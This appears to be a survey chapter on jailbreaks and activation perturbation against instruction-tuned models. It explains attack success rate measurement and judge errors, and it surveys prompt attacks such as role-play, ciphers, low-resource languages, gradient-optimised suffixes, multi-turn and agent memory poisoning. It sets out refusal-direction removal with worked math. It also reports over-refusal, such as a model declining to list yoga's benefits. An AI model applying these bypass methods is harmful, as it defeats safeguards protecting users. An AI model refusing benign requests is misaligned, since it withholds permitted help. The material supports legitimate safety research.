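# Prompt Manipulation and Activation Perturbation as Threats to the Guardrails of Instruction-Tuned Language Models

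## What guardrails are and how their failure is measured

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it further to turn it into an assistant, called an *instruction-tuned model*, and part of this training teaches it to decline requests for help with malware, fraud, weapons and the like. A *guardrail* is any measure meant to stop the model from producing harmful output.

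A *jailbreak* is a prompt, or series of prompts, worded so that the model does what its guardrails should prevent. Guardrails can also fail because of a change to the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs. Such a change, called an *activation perturbation*, can be deliberate or accidental. It can stop the model from refusing even when the prompt is ordinary and the model's *weights*, its stored parameters, stay the same.

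### From text predictor to assistant

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026, *Addition by Subtraction*). The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of these steps.

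Before it is trained as an assistant, the model learns to predict text from a huge body of writing, much of it from the web. That writing includes abuse and instructions for doing harm, and the model learns to continue those too.

That comes with post-training. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which documents the training of a family of open models, describes a typical sequence. The model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it trains on pairs of prompts and good responses, still by predicting the next token. Preference training then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. The last step is reinforcement learning, which rewards the model when a fixed rule finds its answer correct, for instance on a mathematics problem.

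The preference step in that sequence is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a request with a chosen and a rejected answer, it minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(p_new / p_ref) for the chosen answer − log(p_new / p_ref) for the rejected answer ] )

Here p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, p_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model on people's preferences. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses the term RLHF for reinforcement learning against a ready-made reward model, with no new human labels. The reward model scores answers that the model in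 training has just written, whereas DPO uses a fixed set of answer pairs.

*Refusal training* uses the supervised examples and the preference data. A supervised example can pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko explain that in preference data, the rejected answer can contain the harmful content and the chosen answer can decline to give it. The rule-checked step probably adds little, since its data in *OLMo-Detect* are mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the safety stage as relatively small, targeted adjustments to the weights. Presumably, then, the knowledge behind a harmful answer stays in the model, and training changes when the model expresses it.

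### Inner and outer guardrails

Trained refusal is the guardrail inside the model. The guardrails outside it are filters on incoming prompts and outgoing answers, software that rewrites suspicious input, and monitors for misuse. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024) draws the same distinction between model-level and system-level defences and names filtering as the most widely used defence in production.

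An output filter checks the finished text, so it can catch a harmful answer whatever went wrong inside the model. But a jailbroken model can evade the filter, for example by writing the answer in an encoding that the filter cannot read. Anyone who runs an *open-weight model*, one whose weights are free to download, can also omit the filters, leaving trained refusal as the only guardrail.

Mazeika and colleagues limited their large comparison to model-level defences, because a fair test of a filter needs an *adaptive attack*, one designed against that filter. Their attack success rates therefore apply to models without filters. A commercial product with filters may do better, but these rates can't be used to estimate how much better.

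### One token through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, built as a stack of layers. Take the last token of a user's request. The model looks up a vector for it, typically a few thousand numbers long. This vector is the start of the token's *residual stream*, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the work of one layer, leaving out some details, as two additions:

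x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

new xᵢ = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The attention component brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The MLP, a small neural network, then transforms the vector at that one position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities.

An *activation* here is the vector a model holds for one token at one layer. The model computes its activations afresh for each prompt, while its weights, the numbers inside the attention and MLP components, stay the same.

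Each layer adds its output to a running sum, so a vector that an outsider adds at layer 12 reaches layer 13 and later layers just as the model's own output does. The vector also affects later tokens, because attention at those tokens reads from earlier ones. Once it changes an output token, that token becomes part of the input for everything that follows. If the model opens with a refusal or a first line of compliance, the rest of the answer builds on it.

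Chat software also wraps each request in fixed markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. At those markers, the model has processed the whole request but has not yet generated any of its response. Arditi and colleagues looked there for a *refusal direction*, a direction in activation space whose removal makes a model comply.

### Three kinds of access

Someone with prompt access, which every chatbot customer has, can change only the text they send to the model. They can rephrase a request, extend the conversation, try again many times and read the model's output, which sometimes includes token probabilities.

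A person with access to a model's activations can change them while the model runs. The simplest way is to add a *steering vector*. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, write this as x + αv, where x is the residual stream at a chosen layer, v is a unit vector and α sets the strength. Steering requires control of the machine that runs the model, or access to a service that offers steering to its customers. The weights don't change, so the effect ends when the vector is no longer added.

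A person with access to the weights can do all of this and also train the model further, delete parts of it or edit its matrices. Those changes last, and others can copy the altered model. The person can also calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would alter the output. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used gradients from open models to build prompts that also worked on some closed ones. Full access to one model can therefore help an attacker who can only send prompts to another.

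### The attack success rate and the test sets

The usual measure of failure is the *attack success rate*, or ASR. A tester sends N harmful requests q₁ to q_N under attack, collects the responses r₁ to r_N, and has a *judge* J mark each response 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not:

ASR = (1/N) · Σ J(rᵢ, qᵢ)

Some papers call it a compliance rate; Korznikov and colleagues compute theirs in this way.

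Test requests mostly come from a few public sets. AdvBench (Zou and colleagues, 2023) has 500 harmful strings that an attacker must get the model to reproduce exactly, and 500 harmful instructions for which any reasonable attempt to comply counts as a success. HarmBench has 510 behaviours: 200 standard requests, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 with a specific context and 110 with an image. The behaviours range from cybercrime and chemical weapons to harassment and misinformation. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) has 100 harmful requests in ten categories and 100 benign requests on the same topics.

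The benign half is there to catch models that refuse too much, since a model can get a low ASR by refusing harmless requests along with harmful ones. In tests by Chao and colleagues, Llama 2, an open model from Meta, refused more than 60% of the benign requests, compared with 9% for the open model Vicuna.

JailbreakBench took 18% of its harmful requests from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so similar results on all three sets are weaker confirmation than they seem. The requests also differ in how much is at stake if a model complies. One of the HarmBench researchers sampled 20 requests from each of several sets and tried to satisfy them with a search engine. This worked for 50% of the requests from AdvBench and none of the HarmBench requests that came with a context.

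HarmBench also counts a model's clear attempt at a harmful task as a success even if, for example, the malicious code contains errors. This is meant to separate the model's safety training from its skill. An ASR therefore measures how often a model goes along with harmful requests, not how much harm its answers could do.

### Three judges and their errors

The oldest kind of judge searches the response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts everything without one as a success. This takes little compute, but it badly misclassifies text that neither refuses nor helps. Mazeika and colleagues gave a phrase matcher random harmless paragraphs in place of real answers, and it labelled only 28.2% of them correctly. It also counts gibberish as a jailbreak. This is a serious flaw for work on activations, because a strongly perturbed model can stop refusing and stop writing grammatically at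 the same time.

A second option is a classifier, a model trained to label responses. Mazeika and colleagues' classifier correctly labeled 98% of the harmless paragraphs and matched human labels on 93.2% of their validation set. Trained classifiers can still mislabel meaningless text. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study whose classifier flagged responses containing only filler or end-of-text tokens, which the researchers then had to remove.

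The third judge is a general language model with written instructions for grading. These instructions can specify how to grade incoherent text. Korznikov and colleagues instructed their judge to mark nonsense as safe, and when people checked the responses it had marked harmful, 94% were harmful. Accuracy varies a great deal with the model and the instructions, though. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 responses. Three small language models found between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. The HarmBench classifier found 97%, but about one in six of the responses it marked harmful was not. Adding a one-sentence refusal before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer reversed between 39% and 88% of the small models' correct verdicts. Gao had not tuned the instructions, so their wording may explain some of the misses.

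Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report the worst figures in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They collected 6,642 human labels on responses to attacks and found that common safety judges performed close to chance. People labelled only responses that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded easy refusals. The result therefore describes hard cases, and accuracy over a whole test run should be higher. It still casts doubt on the measured success of attacks that generate thousands of responses and keep whichever one the judge flags.

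### A worked example

Suppose a developer sends a model 100 harmful requests, once each, and gets 4 harmful answers. If the same requests yield 42 harmful answers under an attack, the attack success rate (ASR) has risen from 4% to 42%.

With a sample of 100, both rates are fairly uncertain. The standard error of the second is √(0.42 × 0.58 / 100), or about 4.9 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 32% to 52%. That formula works poorly for proportions near zero, so Wilson's method is better for the first rate, and it gives an interval of about 2% to 10%. The rise is too large to be due to chance, but its size as a multiple is much less certain, since "ten times as many" is compatible with anything from about 4 to 28 times. If a new defence brought the 42 down to 35, the developer could not tell whether the defence had helped or the drop was due to chance.

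These intervals assume a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues give the correction. If the true rate is α, the expected reported rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Chao and colleagues measured these errors for six judges on 300 labelled examples. Putting four of them into the formula, with a true rate of 42%, gives the last column.

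| Judge | Harmless responses flagged | Harmful responses missed | Reported ASR if the truth is 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 64.2% | 9.1% | 75% |
| HarmBench classifier | 26.8% | 12.7% | 52% |
| Llama Guard (classifier) | 9.0% | 60.9% | 22% |
| Llama-3-70B (language model) | 11.6% | 5.5% | 46% |

The same model under the same attack could therefore score 22% or 75%. Even with the best judge in the table, a true rate of 4% before the attack would be measured as about 15%. This overestimate is probably smaller in practice, since plain refusals are easier to recognise than the mixture in that sample.

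Gao and Schwinn and colleagues suggest multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of responses it flags as harmful that actually are. This helps, but precision depends on how common harmful responses are. With the error rates above, Llama-3-70B would have a precision of about 86% after the attack and 25% before it, so precision measured in one setting does not apply to another. Using the same judge throughout also does not guarantee a fair comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the reported rates average 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

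The number of tries matters as much as the judge. A model that gives four harmful answers to 100 requests might always answer the same four and refuse the rest, or it might answer every request 4% of the time. The ASR on a single try is 4% in both cases. If an attacker may try each request 50 times and needs only one success, the ASR stays at 4% in the first case but rises to 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or 87%, in the second. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, sampled 50 answers to each at a setting that makes the output more random, and counted a request as a success if any answer was harmful. The success rate was 83%. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study, which also allowed about 50 tries, had reached 88% with a slightly different judge.

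## How prompts get past refusal training

Refusal training relies on examples, which can't cover everything a person might type. A model may refuse a blunt request for malware but answer much the same request when it is framed as a scene in a novel, written in Zulu, or made at the end of a long, friendly conversation. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two causes, *competing objectives* and *mismatched generalisation*, and researchers still use both terms.

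### The two causes

A model is trained to predict text and follow instructions as well as to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make refusal conflict with the other two objectives. For example, a prompt can pair a harmful request with an instruction to begin the answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so the model's training favours following it. Once the model has written the phrase, it is unlikely to refuse, because text that starts enthusiastically rarely turns into an apology.

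Mismatched generalisation occurs when a model has abilities that its refusal training doesn't cover. This happens because pre-training uses far more varied text than refusal training does. GPT-4, for example, could read requests in Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits. Its refusal training probably contained nothing similar, so it could understand an encoded request without having learned to decline it.

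Wei and colleagues tested these ideas on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful prompts from the two companies' safety testing, and labelled the answers by hand. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 8 of the 32 prompts when given rules that excluded the usual wording of refusals, and to none when the rules were reversed. It gave harmful answers to 7 when told to begin with an enthusiastic opening, and to 2 when told to begin with a plain greeting. The gap between 7 and 2 could be due to chance, but the gap between 8 and 0 is hard to explain that way.

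Evidence for mismatched generalisation came from comparing models. Base64 worked on 34% of the prompts with GPT-4 but on only 3% with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not read the encoding, so the more capable model was less safe here. The best role-play prompt worked 75% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude v1.3, which Anthropic had apparently trained to refuse harmful role-play. Claude refused even a harmless request in the same role-play format. But a combination of other techniques still worked on it 84% of the time, so the training seems to have covered one kind of wording and little else.

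Wei and colleagues could not see how either company had trained its model, so they inferred the two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, by looking at which attacks worked. Many prompts, including their strongest combinations of attacks, exploit both causes at once, and a success rate alone can't separate the two. They predicted that making models larger would not remove competing objectives, because the training objective rewards staying close to the original text predictor. They also thought mismatched generalisation might get worse as models gained abilities that refusal training did not cover.

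### The families side by side

Two recent comparisons cover most of the families of attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, with 50 AdvBench requests each. Its judges included a phrase matcher and a language model that gave refusals zero and graded other answers on how specific and convincing they were. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran nine attacks on another small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, as part of a systematisation of research on jailbreaks and agents. They used a language model as judge and checked its verdicts by hand.

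| Attack | Three models: no refusal phrase | Three models: graded harmful | Llama 3.1 8B: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 8.0% | – |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 52.7% | – |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 37.3% | 42% |
| Harmful examples in the prompt | 14.0% | 15.3% | 2% |
| Automatic rewriting | 88.0% | 22.7% | – |
| Refinement by an attacking model (PAIR) | 91.3% | 20.7% | 22% |
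| Low-resource languages | 96.0% | 2.7% | – |
| Cipher | – | – | 40% |
| Gradient-optimised string (GCG) | 66.0% | 26.7% | 0% |
| Genetic search over prompts (AutoDAN) | 63.3% | 36.7% | 76% |

The attacks did not all get the same number of tries, so the ranking within a column is only a rough guide. The averages also combine three models that differ widely. Without any attack, Vicuna gave harmful answers to 24% of the requests, while the other two models gave none.

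### Role-play, persuasion and examples

In role-play, the attacker asks the model to speak as a character or places the request inside a story. Persuasion gives the model a reason to help. Both mainly exploit competing objectives, because the prompt makes compliance seem helpful. Persuasion had the highest graded success rate in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, but the rate ranged from 22% on Llama 2 to 100% on Vicuna. An earlier team had reported 92% on Llama 2. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) point out in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* that this figure allowed ten restarts and fell to 46% with one.

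The choice of judge matters just as much for fiction. In the same comparison, a trained classifier flagged none of the 150 answers to nested-fiction prompts as harmful, while the grading model flagged 56. Nobody labelled those answers by hand, so either judge could be wrong, though the 42% on Llama 3.1 makes a true count of zero look unlikely.

Attackers also combine framings. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. They report that success rose from 14.3% with one framing to 71.4% with three, which they take as support for mismatched generalisation. The evidence is weak because the test had only 70 prompts in seven categories, and the percentages match the number of categories broken, one of seven and five of seven. Two of the framings together did as well as all three. Since one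 of them presented the harmful text as teaching material, competing objectives would explain the result equally well.

A prompt can also contain worked examples in which an assistant answers one harmful request after another. Language models are good at continuing patterns, and continuing this one conflicts with refusing. Twenty such examples did little in the comparison above, except on Vicuna, where the graded rate rose from 24% to 44%. But Andriushchenko and colleagues cite 2024 work by Anil and colleagues, who filled the long inputs of newer models with many more examples and found that the effect grew predictably with the number of examples.

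### Rewording that keeps the meaning

In the rewriting attack, a model rephrases the request over several rounds. The target models answered without a refusal phrase in 88% of cases, but the grader rated the answer harmful in only 22.7% of cases, and almost all of those answers came from Vicuna. One likely reason for the gap is that some rewrites lose the harmful part of the request, so the target model answers a different request.

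In *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) encoded text by replacing each character with another according to a fixed table, so that anyone with the table could recover the original exactly. The encoded text looks much less like the original than an ordinary paraphrase would, so a model must first learn the code, either by fine-tuning (further training on encoded text) or from examples in the prompt. The researchers compared the model on ordinary and encoded versions of the same questions, and decoded its answers before judging them.

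OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini could not work with encoded text at first. After fine-tuning, it scored 83% on ordinary mathematics problems and 88% on encoded ones. It gave harmful answers to 13.3% of ordinary requests and 74.3% of encoded ones. Google's Gemini 3 Flash learned the code from examples in the prompt alone, with little loss of ability, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% on ordinary requests to 43.0% on encoded ones. The rate for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet rose from 0% to 12.0%.

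About a tenth of the fine-tuning data in the main experiment was harmful, which could account for much of the 74.3%. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the fine-tuning on Llama 3 8B with only harmless data. The model still gave harmful answers to 40.3% of encoded requests, compared with 1.7% of ordinary ones. It had learned to work in the new code, but much of its refusal training did not carry over to it. This is probably the cleanest evidence for mismatched generalisation, because the encoded and ordinary requests had the same meaning and were tested on the same model with the same judge.

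When the researchers deleted or replaced characters at random, the model could no longer read the text and stopped giving harmful answers, as the theory predicts. When they inserted extra characters, the result fit the theory less well. The model's mathematics score also fell to zero, but it still gave harmful answers to 36% of the requests. Perhaps a model can recognise the topic of a harmful request even when the text is too garbled for it to solve a mathematics problem.

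### Other languages and encodings

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training. If refusal examples are mostly in English, a model may understand a request in Yoruba or Zulu well enough to answer it but not refuse it. The largest recent test of this idea is *Minionese*, by Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026). The researchers took 385 harmful AdvBench requests, wrote a harmless twin for each, and put all of them into 18 languages in four tiers, from English and Chinese down to Yoruba and Guaraní. They used four manipulations:

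- full translation
- translation of only the words that make the request harmful
- conversion into a different script
- repeated translation back and forth

That made 55,440 prompts, which they gave to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

With full translation, the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B was about 8% in the top tier and over 70% in the lower two, reaching 100% in Yoruba. Changing the script produced a different pattern, with Korean in Latin letters succeeding 99% of the time on Llama, while rewriting French in another script did not work. When only the harmful words were translated, success depended less on the language, and the rate was still 82% for Yoruba and 85% for Zulu, both in the lowest tier.

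Ifebi and colleagues counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success, and the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues shows how much that can inflate the success rate. Nguyen and colleagues tried Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guaraní, and 144 of 150 cases passed the phrase matcher, but only 4 contained a specific and convincing harmful answer. Of the 50 Vicuna answers they read, 31 only translated the request back into English. The filter in *Minionese* removed answers that were very short or in the wrong language, but it would have let a fluent translation through. The 70% and 100% therefore show that refusal fails in these languages, but they are weak evidence of how much useful help an attacker gets.

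*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025), a study of harmful fine-tuning, reports a similar result. Attacks using ciphers and low-resource languages lowered refusal more than they raised the usefulness of the answers, probably because the models wrote poorly in those ciphers and languages. The answers would become more useful as models improve.

The language of a prompt makes less difference to the safety of larger commercial models. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) reran an older multilingual test on 13 recent models in ten languages and collected 81,900 answers. On average, 24.5% of answers were unsafe in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed practically no gap. Lee and colleagues write that the gap was within one point for all the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but they also report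 a gap of 2.8 points for Gemini 3 Pro. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the three models in *Minionese*, had the largest gap, at 17.4 points, so small open models are a poor guide to how other models behave.

The main experiment by Lee and colleagues compared English with Korean on 1,235 tasks about weapons, terrorism, crime and secret information. Professional translators translated the tasks into Korean. The 14 models were safer in Korean on the whole, scoring about 10 points lower on a 100-point harm scale. This was partly because testers had refined the prompts in English against American models, and translation may have spoiled the tricks in them. When the team removed the tricks and asked directly, five closed models complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average, and five open models complied more often, by 6.0 points. Some of the apparent safety was general caution, because the models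 also refused harmless requests more often in Korean.

These results qualify the prediction that mismatched generalisation would worsen with scale. The most capable commercial models have largely closed the gap between languages, presumably because their developers extended safety training to more of them. The substitution code shows that safety training can still fail on a form of text that nobody had thought to include. The failure may occur after a model has registered the harm, since both Ifebi and colleagues and *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) find that a model's activations often still mark a request as harmful in languages where it no longer refuses.

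### Strings found by optimisation

Attackers can also use a program to search for effective wording. The gradient method of Zou and colleagues searches for a string of tokens that, when placed after the request, makes the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. This exploits competing objectives in the same way as asking for an enthusiastic phrase. The string is usually gibberish unlike anything in the refusal examples, so mismatched generalisation probably also contributes.

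Andriushchenko and colleagues showed in 2025 how effective prompt attacks can be when adapted to each model. They wrote a template of instructions and added a string of about 25 tokens. Then they changed a few tokens at random, keeping each change that raised the probability of an agreeable first word in the model's reply. On Llama 2 7B, the template alone never worked, but adding the random search raised the success rate to 50% on 50 AdvBench requests. Starting the search for hard requests from strings that had worked on easier ones raised it to 100%.

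The attacks had a 100% success rate on more than a dozen models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A prompt template alone worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A prompt containing a harmful example worked on a model specially trained to resist gradient-optimised strings. The attackers could not see the Claude models' token probabilities, so they relied mainly on a feature that let customers write the first words of the model's answer, which gave them more control than an ordinary chatbot user has.

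These figures are out of date, because developers have since replaced most of the models. They also depend on GPT-4 as the judge, which wrongly flagged around 20% of answers from one Claude model. The samples are small too, and an attack that succeeds on all 50 requests could have a true success rate of about 93%. The lesson about adaptation still holds. In the tests by Mia and colleagues, gradient-optimised strings failed every time on Llama 3.1 8B, so a developer who had tried only those would have thought the model safe, but a genetic search over readable prompts succeeded 76% of the time.

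### Long conversations and agents

A long conversation lets an attacker spread a request over many turns, each harmless on its own. If the refusal examples used in training are all single requests, they don't cover this case, a failure known as mismatched generalisation. The earlier turns also give the model a helpful exchange to continue, which competes with refusing.

*Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) compared single prompts with conversations on seven commercial models that were already old by then, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Translating a single harmful prompt into an African language rarely worked, and only DeepSeek's model had a success rate above 10%. In 2023, other researchers had measured a rate of 83% for Kiswahili on GPT-3.5 Turbo. But 55 scripted conversations in English produced harmful answers 52.7% to 83.6%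 of the time, depending on the model. The single prompts and the conversations came from different test sets, and the conversations had all succeeded against some model before, so selection explains part of the difference.

The researchers then asked native speakers to correct the translations and carry on the conversations themselves. The average success rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor. But the rate for English, which needed no translation, also rose, from 72.7% to 88.1%, so a good part of the gain probably came from people reacting to what the model wrote.

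An agent is a model that software connects to tools and memory so that it can carry out a task in several steps. Its plans and memory can be unsafe even when its final answer is harmless. Mia and colleagues built an agent around Llama 3.1 8B and attacked it with a method that splits a harmful task into steps and adjusts them after feedback. The share of unsafe plans rose from 26.0% to 91.5%, but the share of harmful final answers went from 13.5% to 11.5%, apparently a difference of one task in 52. After a second attack planted text in the agent's memory, more than 93% of the stored material was unsafe and 17.3% of final answers were harmful.

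When the agent checked its own answers before sending them, no harmful answer got through, but 93.6% of its plans were still unsafe. A test of final answers alone would miss most of this unsafe planning. The planning attack clearly changed what the agent planned, but these figures give no sign that it made the agent's actions worse, since the share of unsafe tool interactions fell from 75% to 68%. The agent also ran on small models, which may plan and act less consistently than the leading ones.

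### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, regardless of the others, all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model refuses a request 99% of the time and each try is independent, the chance that at least one try succeeds is 63.4% after 100 tries (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 99.3% after 500 (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

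Nguyen and colleagues ran a test much like the one by Chouldechova and colleagues. They gave Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered requests 100 times, at the default setting of a popular program for running models. Every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase, and half of them got an answer that the grading model rated harmful. None of them had succeeded when judged on one answer each. The number of tries can also change which attack looks better. On Vicuna, rewriting beat nested fiction by 32 points under the original settings, but trailed by 50 after the researchers gave nested fiction five tries instead of one and cut rewriting back to a single line of revisions.

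The formula assumes that every request has the same p and that earlier tries don't affect later ones. The table below shows how the success rate over a test set changes when p varies between requests but still averages 1% per try.

| How the 1% is spread over requests | 1 try | 100 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request at 1% | 1% | 63% | 99% |
| Most far below 1%, a few well above | 1% | 43% | 70% |
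| One in ten at 10%, the rest at zero | 1% | 10% | 10% |

The middle row uses a beta distribution with parameters 0.5 and 49.5. Any such spread in success rates across requests lowers the result, because extra tries are wasted on requests that have already succeeded or never will. For a test set with a known average success rate, the simple formula therefore gives an upper limit, as long as the attacker keeps repeating the same attack.

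Spread also explains a pattern in real attacks. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) describes an attack that sends many variations of a request, and its success rate roughly follows

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

where N is the number of tries and a and b are constants fitted to the data. This is a power law, which approaches full success much more slowly than the formula with a single p. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses the same pattern in mathematics problems as well as jailbreaks. A mixture of easy requests and very hard ones can produce it, even though each request follows the simple formula. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the law is a clean one, and attributes the faster rise at large N to the limited size of the test sets. Forecasts far beyond the number of tries actually made are therefore risky.

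Tries can also depend on one another. If the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt gets the same answer each time, so repeating it achieves nothing. An attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than independent tries would. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had one model attack another in 21 scenarios where the target acted as an agent. The attacking model saw the target's earlier answers, while the target started afresh each round. The success rate was 0 to 1% on the first try and 8.3 to 19.0% within 15 tries. Fifteen independent tries with a 1% chance each would give a 14% success rate, so only the upper end of that range is clear evidence of learning.

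Repeated tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its refusals, independently each time, a tester who makes 100 tries per request would report an attack success rate of 63%.

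## How a model represents refusal, and what prompts do to it

An attack success rate shows whether a prompt works, but not what it changes inside the model. To find that out, researchers compare the model's activations on requests it refuses with those on requests it answers. The best-known finding is that the two sets of activations differ largely along one direction.

### The refusal direction

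Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the markers between the request and the answer. For each layer and marker they computed a difference in means,

r = μ − ν

where μ is the average activation over the harmful instructions and ν is the average over the harmless ones. Each pairing of a layer with a marker gives one candidate for r. The researchers tried the candidates on 32 more instructions of each kind. They kept the one that best stopped refusals when removed and caused them when added, with little other effect on the model.

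To remove the direction, they scaled r to length 1, which gives r̂, and subtracted the part of each activation x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

They removed the direction at every layer and token so that no later component could restore it. They added the direction at a single layer, using x′ = x + r.

Suppose a residual stream has only two numbers, and the harmful instructions average (4, 6) and the harmless ones (1, 2). Then r = (3, 4), which has length 5, and r̂ = (0.6, 0.8). A new harmful request has the activation (5, 5). Its component along r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, so removal gives (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). A harmless request at (2, 1) has a component of 2, and removal also takes it to (0.8, −0.6), so the two requests now have the same activation. Adding r to the harmless request instead gives (5, 5), the activation of the harmful one. A real model has thousands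 of other dimensions, which still hold the subject of the request after removal, so the model can answer a question it would otherwise have refused.

The unmodified models refused nearly all of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and wrote unsafe answers. Adding the direction increased refusals on 100 harmless instructions. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026), in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, repeated the removal on seven newer models and measured an average success rate of 93.1%.

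Removal did little damage to the models' abilities. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points, perhaps because some of its questions are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

Arditi and colleagues also removed the refusal direction by editing the model weights, which is mathematically equivalent to removing it from the activations, and tested the edited models on 159 HarmBench requests. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of the requests. With its default system prompt, the rate was 4.4%. The Qwen models showed hardly any gap. The Llama 2 result fits poorly with the single-direction account, because a system prompt could not have restored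 the model's refusals if they had all depended on the removed direction.

### Several directions with one main effect

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some kinds concerned unsafe requests, such as those involving crime or hate speech, while others had little to do with safety, such as refusals of requests that leave out necessary information or need an ability the model lacks. Each direction came from 32 prompts that call for a refusal and 32 that don't.

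Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In Gemma 2, typical pairs of the 11 directions scored 0.4 to 0.6 and several were close to 0, so the directions are clearly distinct. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect. The test set had 200 prompts, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. Steering along any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, which ranged from moral disapproval to a short statement that the request was unclear.

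That similarity is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks, because differences between the directions can't show up when a model refuses nearly everything. At lower strengths, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts still rose together, but the directions from non-safety requests raised them a little more gradually. The direction for incomplete requests barely changed Qwen's refusal rates.

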